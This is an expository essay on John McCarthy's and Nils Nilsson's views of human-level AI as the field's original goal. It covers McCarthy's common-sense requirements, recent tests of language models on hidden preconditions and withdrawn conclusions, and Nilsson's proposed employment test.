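# John McCarthy and Nils Nilsson on human-level AI as the field's original goal

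## What McCarthy and Nilsson meant by AI's original goal

Human-level AI is a machine with the general abilities of a human. John McCarthy (1927–2011) and Nils Nilsson (1933–2019), two founders of artificial intelligence research, used the term for what they saw as their field's long-term goal. Many people now call much the same goal artificial general intelligence (AGI). Both men thought that AI researchers had set out to build such a machine but had then settled for programs that do one thing well. McCarthy wrote mostly about what the machine would have to handle. Nilsson proposed measuring progress towards it by counting the human jobs that machines could do.

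### Two careers

McCarthy gave the field its name in 1955, when he needed a title for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. In 1958, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he began work on Lisp, a programming language whose basic data are lists of symbols. Lisp remained the main language of AI research for about thirty years. He moved to Stanford in 1962 and started an AI laboratory there. Most of his own research went into what he called logical AI. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) explained to lay readers that a logical AI program holds its general knowledge, the facts of its situation and its goals as sentences in a language of mathematical logic, and decides what to do by inferring that certain actions will serve those goals.

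Nilsson spent the first half of his career at SRI, a research institute near Stanford, where he worked on Shakey, a wheeled robot that planned its own movements. He later joined the Stanford faculty, and in 1982–83 he was president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society in the United States. Long before he made jobs a test of human-level AI, Nilsson (1984) asked in *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* whether machines capable of reasoning, judgment and perception would put people out of work.

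McCarthy and Nilsson knew each other's work well. In lecture slides, McCarthy listed Nilsson among the researchers who had tried since 1958 to formalise common sense in logic, and Nilsson interviewed McCarthy for the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007). But they are usually named together because both were disappointed with the direction of AI research. The field's standard textbook groups them with Marvin Minsky and Patrick Winston, both of MIT, as influential founders who thought AI was putting too much effort into ever better programs for single tasks such as chess or speech recognition. These founders wanted the field to pursue what they called human-level AI instead, and held a first symposium on it in 2004.

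### Human level as a yardstick

McCarthy saw the ultimate effort in AI as writing programs that could solve problems and achieve goals in the world as well as people do. Nilsson had described the same goal in *Eye on the Prize* (1995) as programs with the general problem-solving abilities of humans. Ten years later, in "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!", he wrote that a machine of truly human-level intelligence ought to be capable of "many of the things humans are able to do", a remark quoted in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013). "Many" is looser than McCarthy's wording, but both men emphasized breadth, so a chess program that beats every grandmaster but can do nothing else does not qualify.

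In "human-level AI", "human" describes how well the machine must perform, and the machine may use any method. In the Computer History Museum interview, Nilsson spoke of using computers to imitate intelligence, and McCarthy quibbled with the word "imitate". He said intelligence is a matter of being able to do certain things, whether a human, a Martian or a mechanism does them. He took a similar view of the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which an observer exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. McCarthy thought anyone should accept a machine as intelligent if it passes, but that an intelligent machine might fail if it did not know enough about people to pass for one.

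McCarthy conceded in the 2007 article that nobody could yet give a firm definition of intelligence without referring to people. He thought researchers could not say in general which computational procedures they wanted to call intelligent, because they understood some of the mechanisms of intelligence and not others. They could still compare programs with people, since anyone can see that a person can do something a program cannot without having a theory of intelligence. McCarthy also did not expect a single score to be an adequate measure. He thought a computer's IQ score would correlate only weakly with its usefulness, and he observed that programs of the time might have abilities that children normally develop only as teenagers while lacking some that two-year-olds have.

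McCarthy also had a general argument against insisting on definitions. In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, a 1996 paper that appeared in a journal in 2007, he called it a waste of time to define precisely a concept that is approximate by nature. For many rocks, there is no truth of the matter about whether they belong to Mount Everest, yet it is plainly true that Hillary and Tenzing climbed it in 1953. McCarthy was writing about the concepts that a reasoning program would need and did not apply the point to "human-level AI" itself, but it applies there too. Nobody in 2007 could mistake an existing program for a human-level one. However, a machine that outdoes people at half of what they do and fails at the other half is a borderline case, and on McCarthy's view there may be no true answer about whether it is human-level.

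Nilsson proposed measuring progress toward human-level AI by counting the jobs machines could do. McCarthy would not predict when AI would reach that level. His slides for a talk, *Dartmouth and Beyond*, give the time as "Maybe five years. Maybe 500 years." He thought the field still lacked fundamental ideas, and nobody can predict when those will come.

### The early record

Mitchell (2023), in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, still calls human-level or greater machine intelligence the "original goal". The early documents show that several founders hoped for this, but they are much weaker evidence that the founders agreed to work on it.

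McCarthy believed that the first scientific discussion of human-level machine intelligence was a lecture Turing gave in 1947. Turing developed the idea as a goal in his 1950 paper, but McCarthy complained that the paper did not explain how to reach it. That criticism is a little harsh, since Turing ended the paper by suggesting that researchers write a simple program resembling a child's mind and then educate it.

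According to McCarthy, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon were the first people to start programming computers for general intelligence, in 1954. Their General Problem Solver (GPS), which followed a few years later, treats a problem as turning one expression into another using a fixed set of rules. The program compares the current expression with the target, picks a difference and looks for a rule that reduces that kind of difference. If the rule does not yet apply, the program first works on the smaller problem of making it apply. For example, to turn "if not P, then Q" into "P or Q", the program looks for a rule that changes the connective and finds one that rewrites "if A, then B" as "not A, or B". This gives "not not P, or Q", and cancelling the double negative gives "P or Q".

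McCarthy thought Newell and Simon were over-optimistic because they had an inadequate idea of what human-level intelligence requires. He did not explain this immediately, but his reason can be found in the rest of his paper. Before GPS can start, a person has to write down the expressions and the permitted steps, and so has to decide what matters in the problem. McCarthy held that a human-level machine would have to decide for itself what is relevant.

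Simon said in 1957 that, "in a visible future", machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind had taken on. But he and Newell also wanted to model how people think, and they compared the steps GPS took with those of human subjects working on the same problems. A psychologist can pursue that second aim without wanting a machine that does everything people do.

The Dartmouth proposal is harder to interpret. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories proposed that ten people study artificial intelligence for two months in the summer of 1956. The study would be based on the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The group would try to find out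 how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves.

The four proposers hoped only for a significant advance on one or more of these problems. They listed seven separate topics, among them neuron nets, the efficiency of calculations and the role of randomness in creative thought. They did not name human level as a target or propose a machine that would combine the results, although a machine with "every feature" of intelligence would presumably amount to the whole of human intelligence.

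Their individual plans were even narrower. Shannon wanted to study how to compute reliably with unreliable parts, and to design brain models for very simple environments before moving to harder ones. Minsky wanted a machine that would learn by trial and error and build a model of its surroundings, so it could test solutions internally before acting. Rochester hoped to produce originality through controlled randomness. McCarthy planned to devise an artificial language, with some of the conciseness of English and its capacity for self-reference, that a computer might use to learn to play games well and do other tasks.

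A mailing list appended to one copy of the proposal, evidently after the workshop, comes closer to defining the field. It describes the problem as making a machine behave "in ways that would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". The standard is human, but it applies to one piece of behaviour at a time, so a good checkers program meets it.

McCarthy said he chose the name "artificial intelligence" to state the field's goal. In a memoir of the workshop, *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), he recalled that Shannon had wanted a modest title for a volume of papers they were editing, that many of the papers seemed pedestrian, and that he therefore wanted to "nail the flag to the mast" for the summer study. Newell and Simon kept using "complex information processing" for some years, but McCarthy said people eventually accepted the importance of a name that expresses the long-term goal.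 He was writing three decades after the event and warned readers that he had not looked at any documents. He also gave more practical reasons for the name, telling the Computer History Museum that he had to call the workshop something. According to AI Newsletter's *Fiftienth Anniversary Issue* (2006), he also wanted to escape association with cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. The workshop did not produce a common programme. Most participants stayed only briefly, and McCarthy remembered "no real joint work".

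Better evidence comes from the Advice Taker, a program that McCarthy proposed at a symposium in England two years later. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1958) stated that the ultimate objective was to make programs that "learn from their experience as effectively as humans do". He listed five features that a system would need to "evolve intelligence of human order", and concentrated on the requirement that a simple statement be enough to produce an interesting change in behaviour. He argued that a program can learn only what someone could tell it, so the first step was a program that takes advice. Its users would improve it by stating facts, much as they would instruct a person, and would need to know little about how it worked.

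McCarthy's example is a man at his desk who wants to get to the airport. The Advice Taker has facts such as *at(desk, home)*, *at(car, home)* and *at(airport, county)*, and the rule that if *x* is at *y* and *y* is at *z*, then *x* is at *z*. It also has the facts that the home is walkable and the county is drivable. From these it deduces that the man can walk to the car, that he will then be at the car, that he can then drive to the airport, and that walking and then driving will get him there. Its final conclusion is an instruction to walk to the car, which starts the action. The whole deduction uses sixteen premises. McCarthy required that fourteen of them already be in the memory of a machine as good as a person at finding its way around. Otherwise the programmer would have anticipated the problem, and the program could not be said to have common sense.

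McCarthy could say only tentatively how the machine would pick those premises out of everything else it knew. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected that a proper formalisation of even this small example would be much longer and more complex, and later work proved him right. McCarthy had also promised that the program would express its own rules of thumb for searching as sentences. Almost forty years later, he admitted that neither he nor anyone else had been able to start on that. Despite these problems, the 1958 paper is still good evidence of McCarthy's goal, and he was explicit that the standard was human.

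The evidence about the rest of the field is mixed. In 1967 Minsky predicted, as quoted by Mitchell, that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved", which is hard to read as a forecast about single tasks. In 1971 Nilsson defined the goal of AI work as building machines that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence, and a program that performs one such task meets that definition. In 1995 Nilsson wrote that the early field's main goal had been programs with the general problem-solving abilities of humans.

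## McCarthy's account of what human-level AI requires

McCarthy's fullest account of what a human-level machine would have to cope with is *From Here to Human-Level AI*, which he wrote in 1996 and continued to revise. One surviving copy cites a textbook from 1998, and that spring he gave a lecture, *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, with nearly the same abstract. When the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the paper in 2007, McCarthy added two sentences to the start of the abstract. In them, he repeated his view that nobody can reliably predict when human-level AI will arrive, but said that people will achieve it and that he was inclined to bet on the 21st century. He left the rest of the abstract unchanged, which suggests that he thought a decade of research had not changed the problem much.

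McCarthy saw two routes to human-level AI. The first is to find out how the human mind works and simulate it. People cannot observe their own thinking well enough to do this, so this route depends on progress in psychology and neurophysiology. The second is to study the problems that the world presents to anything trying to achieve goals in it, and write programs that solve them. McCarthy took the second route, but he expected both to succeed eventually and thought of them as being in a race.

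### The common sense informatic situation

The paper's central claim is that a human-level machine must succeed in what McCarthy called the common sense informatic situation. In this situation, the known facts are incomplete, nobody can fully work out the consequences of an action, and nothing limits in advance which facts may matter. He contrasted this with a bounded informatic situation, in which a person has already decided what to take into account. Much of celestial mechanics, for example, considers only Newtonian gravity. If gas escaping from a comet turns out to affect its path, a person has to write a new theory. Adding probabilities does not remove the bound, because a person still has to fix the list of possibilities. McCarthy thought almost all experimental work in AI up to then, and maybe all of it, was bounded in this way.

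His main example is an exam question in which physics students must find the height of a building using a barometer. The intended solution is to read the barometer at the bottom and top of the building, then calculate the height of a column of air that weighs as much as the difference in mercury. Mercury is about 11,000 times as dense as air, so if the mercury column is about 9 mm shorter at the top, the building is about 9 mm times 11,000, or 100 metres, high.

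But a student could also drop the barometer from the roof and time the fall. By Galileo's law, *s* = ½*gt*², it lands after about 4.5 seconds. Or the student could compare shadows. If a 30 cm barometer casts a 15 cm shadow, the building's shadow will be 50 metres long. McCarthy's list also includes lowering the barometer on a string and measuring the string, abseiling down the wall with the barometer as a measuring rod, and ignoring the barometer, counting the storeys and multiplying by ten feet. The student could even offer the janitor the barometer in return for telling them the height.

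To mark these answers, an examiner can't rely on Galileo's law without also knowing that buildings have roofs, that people can get onto them, and that nothing sticks out of the wall to block the barometer's fall. The shadow method needs a sunny day. The janitor's answer depends on what janitors tend to know and whether this one would like a barometer. Even the choice between the two physics answers depends on facts about instruments, since misreading the mercury by 1 mm changes the answer by 11 metres, while a stopwatch error of a tenth of a second changes it by less than five metres. An examiner who wrote down everything relevant to all these answers would still be unprepared for a student who looked up the building's plans at city hall.

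According to McCarthy, people solve such problems by bounding the situation themselves. A student who knows the question comes from a physics examination infers that only air pressure is supposed to matter. A human-level program would have to make that inference itself, without relying on a programmer to make it beforehand. The inference is tentative, since the student would drop it on learning that the examiner gives marks for ingenuity.

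### Circumscription

In ordinary mathematical logic, whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when more premises are added, a property called monotonicity. McCarthy needed nonmonotonic reasoning, in which a new fact can invalidate an earlier conclusion.

In *Missionaries and Cannibals* (1980), part of a longer paper, McCarthy explained the need with a well-known puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a rowboat that holds two, and if the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, the cannibals will eat them. McCarthy imagined someone who responds to the puzzle by proposing to walk to a bridge upstream. When told there is no bridge, he proposes a helicopter, and then a winged horse. When shown the proper solution, he objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it. People normally understand the puzzle without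 a list of exclusions, and no list could rule out every such possibility.

McCarthy's proposed remedy was circumscription, which he defined in *Circumscription* (1980). It formalises the conjecture that the only objects with a certain property are those that can be shown to have it. A program using it assumes that there is no bridge unless the facts require one, and that the boat works unless the facts require something to be wrong with it. In *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (1986), he built the method mainly around abnormality, so that a program assumes as few abnormalities as the facts allow.

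The usual illustration is a bird. Minsky had used it in 1982 when he questioned whether logic suited common sense, and McCarthy drafted *A Bird Can Fly* (1982) in reply. In the version on his 2004 slides, McCarthy (2004) gave a program rules that amount to the following:

1. A thing that is not abnormal in aspect 1 does not fly.
2. A bird is abnormal in aspect 1.
3. A bird that is not abnormal in aspect 2 flies.
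4. A penguin is abnormal in aspect 2.
5. A penguin that is not abnormal in aspect 3 does not fly.

Suppose the program is told only that Tweety is a bird. Rule 2 makes Tweety abnormal in aspect 1, so rule 1 does not apply. Nothing makes Tweety abnormal in aspect 2, so the program assumes Tweety is normal in that aspect and concludes by rule 3 that Tweety flies. If the program is then told that Tweety is a penguin, with no change to the rules, rule 4 makes Tweety abnormal in aspect 2, which blocks rule 3. Nothing makes Tweety abnormal in aspect 3, so the program concludes by rule 5 that Tweety does not fly.

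In symbols, let *E* be the rules, *P* abnormality and *Z* flying, which may vary while the facts about what is a bird or a penguin stay fixed. The circumscription of *P* is then

*E*(*P*, *Z*) ∧ ∀*P*′ ∀*Z*′ [*E*(*P*′, *Z*′) → ¬(*P*′ < *P*)]

where *P*′ < *P* means that everything abnormal under *P*′ is abnormal under *P*, but not the other way round. The formula requires the rules to hold and rules out any way of satisfying them with a strictly smaller set of abnormalities. For the five rules above, it implies that the things that fly are exactly the birds that are not penguins.

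Some critics suggested that probabilities would be a simpler method, since a bridge is merely unlikely. McCarthy answered that people picture the normal crossing before they think of bridges or sea monsters, so they need a way to form that picture before they have anything to assign probabilities to. This is a good reply, but circumscription had its own problems. Someone has to decide which properties to minimise. McCarthy had hoped that one simple theory of abnormality would cover all his examples, but he admitted that this did not work when he tried it.

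### The other requirements

A program in the common sense informatic situation would also have to use approximate concepts, such as Mount Everest, whose boundary is unclear, or the welfare of a chicken. Feeding a chicken helps it and wringing its neck harms it, but McCarthy thought there was no truth of the matter about whether it is better off living in luxury before being slaughtered or escaping and risking hunger and foxes. A program should still be able to use the fact that killing the chicken lowers its welfare, even when its level of welfare is indeterminate.

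McCarthy worked most on elaboration tolerance, the ability to take in added facts without someone restating the problem from scratch. The computer scientist Saul Amarel had reduced the missionaries and cannibals puzzle to three digits, the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The puzzle begins at 331 and ends at 000. Because there are only 32 combinations, a student can easily write a program that finds the eleven crossings. But McCarthy was interested in the step Amarel had already done himself, which was deciding that only those three numbers mattered.

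To test for that part, McCarthy (2003), in *Elaboration Tolerance*, listed 20 variants that people handle easily. In one, there is an oar on each bank, and the boat needs both oars to carry two people. In another, the boat leaks, so someone must bail while others row. In a third, three missionaries alone with a cannibal can convert him. In a fourth, one of the missionaries is Jesus Christ, who can walk on water. One of McCarthy's formalisations has a rule that every group in the boat must number more than zero and fewer than three. He could let Jesus across by rewriting the rule to leave him out of the count, but he called this "education by brain surgery", because the editor has to know how the rule is written. He wanted to add a sentence instead, and found that it works to state that if a group can cross, so can the same group with Jesus. But this sentence leaves out walking on water, and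 he thought it was probably a cheat too. He did not know how to write a formalisation that would tolerate even most of his variants.

One of the related difficulties in reasoning about actions is the qualification problem, which is how to act without listing every precondition. For example, wearing clothes is a precondition for air travel, but travel agents don't mention it.

McCarthy also wanted programs to treat contexts as objects they could reason about. For example, "Holmes" refers to a judge in the context of American legal history and a poet in the context of American literary history. A program should be able to reason from outside both contexts that the poet was the judge's father. It would also need some introspection, at least to judge whether it was using its thinking time well, and better heuristics, or ways of narrowing a search. McCarthy thought the largest qualitative gap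 between people and computers was in heuristics, though computers' speed disguised it in many applications. Ideally, a general reasoner given the right advice would run at a fixed fraction, perhaps a twentieth, of the speed of a program built for the task.

Most of McCarthy's requirements for human-level AI do not depend on logic. He wrote that his points about approximate concepts, nonmonotonic reasoning and elaboration tolerance hold whether a system uses logic, human language or something else. His 2004 slides add self-awareness, counterfactual reasoning and telling appearance from reality, and apply the requirements equally to neural networks. He thought researchers using other methods would also have to face elaboration tolerance, and that perhaps they had not noticed yet. However, circumscription and his particular way of formalising contexts were each a logician's device for meeting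 one of the requirements, and a different kind of machine could do without them.

### His forecasts

McCarthy was once more confident about when human-level AI would arrive. Open Philanthropy's (2016) review of early forecasts cites the roboticist Hans Moravec's claim that McCarthy started his Stanford project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. By 2004, McCarthy's estimate was five to five hundred years, a range so wide that almost no outcome could refute it.

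In the same slides, McCarthy asked whether another thousandfold increase in computer speed, more facts for CYC (a hand-built database of common sense), or bigger neural nets would be enough for human-level AI. He answered "No" and thought the field most likely needed fundamental new ideas.

McCarthy also pointed to particular things that programs could not do. Go programs were far weaker than chess programs, and he blamed this on the lack of a method for analysing parts of a position separately and then working out how they interact. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol without being given a theory of how to divide up a position. It combined search with neural networks that assessed the whole board.

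In a lecture abstract, *The Logical Road to Human Level AI* (2005), McCarthy complained that no program could learn any branch of science from textbooks on the Web. Language models now largely have this ability. They learn a great deal of science from text, much of it from the Web, though they do so by predicting words across far more text than anyone could read rather than by working through one textbook as a student would.

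### Common sense in current language models

Language models meet the formal side of elaboration tolerance almost trivially, because anyone can add a sentence to a puzzle before giving it to a model. Experiments are needed to determine whether the model uses the added sentence correctly.

Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, included a variant of another old river puzzle, in which a traveller must not leave a wolf alone with a goat or a goat alone with a cabbage. The traveller weighs 60 kg, the wolf and the goat 10 kg each, and the cabbage 1 kg. The raft carries 70 kg, and a 1 kg dove provides 5 kg of lift when held. The familiar solution takes seven crossings, but three are enough here. The traveller takes the goat across, returns alone, then crosses with the wolf, the cabbage and the dove, for a total load of 67 kg after the lift. Four leading models averaged 0.796 out of 1, with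 partial credit, which is a good score because the designers kept only problems that stumped at least two of their three target models.

The same four averaged 0.482 on a problem closer to the barometer, in which a historian supplies a letter dated 1955 and asks where and when the meeting it mentions took place. The letterhead has a ZIP code, which the United States didn't introduce until 1963, so the letter is probably a forgery. Nothing in the question suggests that postal history is relevant.

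Testers have also made mistakes with river-crossing puzzles. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported that reasoning models mostly failed a version with three pairs of people, which takes only 11 moves. But *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed out that some of the larger cases in that test had no solution, because a three-seat boat cannot get more than five pairs across. McCarthy had earlier gotten the same limit wrong, writing that four pairs could cross with three seats but five could not, until Joohyung Lee corrected him.

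In the best-known recent failure, which a Mastodon user posted in February 2026, he asked four assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash his car. All four recommended walking. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) notes that people discussing the post connected it with the frame problem, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. The failure is closer to the qualification problem, because the assistants missed the unstated precondition that the car must be at the car wash.

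A right answer to this question doesn't prove much either, because a model may favour driving regardless of the question. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote 100 pairs of everyday choices, with one small edit between the two versions in each pair. In the car wash pair, someone going to wash a car should drive, while someone going to buy a gift card should walk. They gave each version to ten models seven times and compared the results with human raters' judgments. The table shows how often four of the models chose the more cautious option, such as driving.

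| | When the hidden condition applies | When it does not |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as the raters, and the other nine models did worse. The human scores are inflated because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the items. Most of the missed conditions, like the one in the car wash example, required some object to be at the destination. In a separate test of seven models with public weights, Li and colleagues varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The models' preference for walking weakened with distance in much the same way whether the errand was getting coffee or washing a car. Needing the car only changed the distance at which the models switched to driving, and six of the seven did not switch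 until somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

Models often fail to apply knowledge they have. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 1,145 tasks with an impossible premise, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, surrounded by numbers that could prompt a model to calculate. The best model avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. The researchers selected items that made models fail, so this result doesn't measure how often models make such errors in everyday use. When asked about the same facts without the misleading task, the models usually knew them.

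Models' answers also depend a great deal on how the instructions are worded, whereas a competent person would remember the car without special instructions. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car wash question correctly in all 100 trials with a short prompt that set out a reasoning procedure, but in only 0% to 30% of trials when the same procedure was inside a long commercial prompt. Li and colleagues found that prompts of this sort rarely made models better at telling the two halves of a pair apart.

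Withdrawing a conclusion is harder for models than drawing one. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) built conversations from patterns that Vladimir Lifschitz, a logical AI researcher, collected in 1989. They used invented words, so that models could not rely on prior knowledge, and added facts one at a time. Nearly all of the nine models accepted supporting facts more readily than facts that defeated their current answer. Several correctly reported that a new fact weakened the conclusion but still kept it. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.1 gave the right verdict 64% of the time on the easier default-rule conversations and 55% on the harder ones.

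Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, interrupted models with a correction partway through mathematics and programming problems. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late. Adding a short instruction prevented this loss on easier mathematics and reduced it on harder tasks. The test demands more than McCarthy did. He wanted a machine to take in a new fact without someone reformulating the problem, but he did not rule out the machine thinking the problem through again. The researchers had to use mostly fairly small models, because commercial services do not allow this kind of interruption.

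None of these experiments included models released since August 2026, and scores on such tests tend to rise quickly. The failures are therefore better evidence of what has been difficult for language models than of what they will be unable to do.

### Do the 2026 proofs count?

In 2026 AI systems proved several conjectures that had defeated mathematicians for decades. In one respect this is far from what McCarthy was asking for, because a mathematical conjecture is about as bounded as a problem can be. People have fixed the axioms in advance, and a computer can check a finished proof. *ArgGYM* (2026), which presents a test of reasoning with exceptions, partly credits such checking for recent progress in mathematics, code and formal logic, because it lets developers reward a model automatically for correct answers. Developers have far fewer automatic checks for reasoning in which a new fact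 can overturn a conclusion.

Finding a proof is less bounded than checking one. McCarthy's example of a creative solution was the mutilated checkerboard, a board with two opposite corners removed. The remaining 62 squares can't be covered by 31 dominoes, because each domino covers one square of each colour, and the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. The solution depends on colour, which plays no part in the rules for placing dominoes. McCarthy also counted mathematics, including how its structures correspond to things in the world, as part of the common sense informatic situation.

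The proofs are therefore strong evidence that machines have closed much of the gap in heuristics, although McCarthy's standard was stricter, as he wanted programs that search no more than people do. They are only weak evidence about common sense, because a system that can prove a famous conjecture may still advise someone who wants their car washed to walk to the car wash.

### More of the same, or new ideas?

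One reading of this record is that McCarthy was wrong about bigger neural nets, because scale supplied what he thought would need new ideas. Neural networks were already decades old in 2004. Developers made them far larger, trained them on a large part of the Web, and got programs that accept added facts in plain English and usually use them sensibly.

But today's methods may be the new ideas McCarthy said the field needed. The transformer, the network design behind most language models, dates from 2017. Developers then had to work out how to turn a program that predicts the next word into one that follows instructions and reasons at length. Language models also get around McCarthy's objection to probabilities in a way he did not discuss. They work with a fixed list of possible next words, but words can describe a bridge, a sea monster or anything else, so fixing the list excludes very little.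 On this view he was right that the field needed new ideas, and the remaining failures with hidden conditions and withdrawn conclusions may mean that it needs more.

McCarthy never explained what would count as a fundamental new idea, so it is hard to judge whether his prediction was right. In 2004 he still thought the engineering approach, which included logic, was ahead of imitating biology, and he was wrong. But he also made what so far looks like his best forecast, that a learning system might reach human-level performance before anyone understood how to represent the knowledge it uses.

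## Nilsson's employment test

McCarthy's requirements give researchers problems to work on, but they don't show how close the field is to human-level AI. Nilsson proposed a measure in his 2005 essay. In a passage that Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes at length, he suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", which AI programs pass if they can do the jobs humans ordinarily do. Progress is the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably, or *k*/*N* if they can do *k* of the *N* jobs on a list.

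Nilsson chose jobs because they are among the things a human-level machine should be able to do. The Turing test samples human abilities only through conversation, and a machine either passes or fails. The fraction of jobs that machines can do can also show partial progress. In *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, Nilsson (2010) later explained that he meant every kind of paid work, from unskilled labour to management.

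Nilsson expected some colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult because nobody would ever automate all those jobs. He replied, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" Humans do all those jobs, so this is a fair answer to anyone who claims to want human-level AI. Nilsson was slightly less demanding elsewhere in the essay, though. Brynjolfsson (2022), an economist who warns that automating human work could leave people powerless, quotes him as writing that human-level AI would make it possible to automate "most" of the tasks people do for pay.

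In a later passage, which MIRI quotes, Nilsson proposed testing only whether "we have the capability to automate" the jobs, not whether machines had actually replaced the workers. His reason was partly that many jobs would disappear anyway, as making buggy whips had. By 2010 he was describing human-level AI as "knowing how to build" machines that can do what people are now paid for. Under that wording the machine need not exist, which makes the score harder to check, because engineers can disagree about whether they know how to build a robot roofer's helper until one of them builds it.

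Machines can be capable of far more work than they are used for. According to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), today's robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings. But they can compete with human workers on cost for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling as they have, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%.

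### Scoring the 22 jobs

Nilsson gave 22 example jobs from America's Job Bank, which listed more than 1,500 according to his lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008). The table sorts the 22 by what the work mainly involves. The sorting is only illustrative, since most jobs involve a mixture.

| Manual work (9) | Dealing with people (7) | Documents, data and code (6) |
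|---|---|---|
| Maid and housekeeping cleaner | Meeting and convention planner | Financial examiner |
| Roofer's helper | Receptionist | Computer programmer |
| Farm, greenhouse, nursery worker | Library assistant | Procurement and sales engineer |
| Dishwasher | Lodging manager | Paralegal |
| Home health aide | Tour guide and escort | Proofreader |
| Small engine repairer | Retail salesperson | Geographer |
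| Engine and other machine assembler | Marriage and family counselor | |
| Security guard | | |
| Hand packer and packager | | |

Software without a body could do at most the 13 jobs in the second and third columns, for a score of 13/22, or 59%. Even that is generous, because library assistants shelve books, tour guides walk around with their groups, and shop staff fetch things from the stockroom. Without those three jobs, the maximum is 10/22, or 45%. With only 22 jobs on the list, a score of 59% would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way as an estimate for the full list, even if Nilsson had picked the jobs at random.

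Nilsson gave every job title equal weight, so geographers count for as much as retail salespeople. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 workers, 10 geographers and 40 programmers earn $100,000 each, while 450 home health aides and 500 retail salespeople earn $30,000 each. Machines that can do the first two jobs score 50% by job title, but only 5% by number of workers and about 15% by wages ($5 million out of $33.5 million). Counting titles suits Nilsson's purpose, because he was interested in the variety of things a machine could do, but a government worried about unemployment would do better to count workers.

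### The educable system

However, the fraction doesn't distinguish a general machine from a collection of narrow ones. Suppose 22 companies each write a program that does one job on the list and nothing else. Together the programs score 22 out of 22, and so does a single system that has learned all 22 jobs. If someone then adds a 23rd job, the single system can learn it, but the specialised programs can't do it until somebody writes another program.

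Nilsson wanted to pursue full automation by building a single system rather than special-purpose programs. In a passage quoted in *Evolving definitions of powerful AI*, a compilation of definitions, he argued for "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn, or be taught, any of the thousands of jobs humans do. Such a system would start with limited built-in abilities and gain the rest through education.

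The idea goes back to Turing's proposal to educate a childlike program. Nilsson combined this with Minsky's 1961 advice that a learning system needs a graded sequence of problems, each solvable with methods it developed on earlier ones. He also liked a list of starting abilities from the roboticist Rodney Brooks: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. Nilsson thought people could educate machines with these abilities as they educate each other, but he expected the abilities to be very hard to achieve.

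Nilsson had been making similar proposals for decades. In his 1983 presidential address to AAAI, he called for a project to develop a "computer individual", a program with a continuing existence in time. In 1996 he proposed a more concrete challenge: build a robot that could run errands in an ordinary office building. The robot would have to do whatever the occupants might reasonably expect of a machine with its sensors and arms, including tasks its programmers had not anticipated. It would also have to work for a year without returning to the factory for reprogramming. This tests generality better than the fraction of jobs machines can do, because programmers can't write programs in advance for tasks they haven't anticipated.

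A high score on the employment test would still be some indirect evidence of generality, since writing and maintaining 1,500 separate programs would be a huge amount of work. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that skill at particular tasks is a poor proxy for intelligence, which he defined as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. To apply his idea to employment, a tester would pick a job the machine had never done and record how much teaching it needed.

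### Objections to the test

Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the MIRI article, preferred the employment test to three alternatives but admitted it was a bit unfair. He doubted any single human could pass vocational exams for a long list of jobs. He answered that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all of them if they had a lifetime to train for each, and that an AGI could train much faster.

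This is a good reason to expect a human-level machine to be able to *learn* any job, but a weaker reason to treat a perfect score as human level. A paralegal who could also wash dishes, pack boxes, clean rooms and pick fruit would score 5 out of 22, or 23%. A machine that scored 100% would match the whole workforce, which no individual human does.

Another problem is that jobs change when machines arrive. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist writing for the OECD, pointed out that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people used to do. In another OECD chapter, José Hernández-Orallo gave the example of phone navigation, where the phone shows the best routes but a person still chooses one. Similarly, Nilsson's list includes the job of dishwasher, but in many restaurants a machine already washes the dishes, and the human dishwasher scrapes, loads and stacks them.

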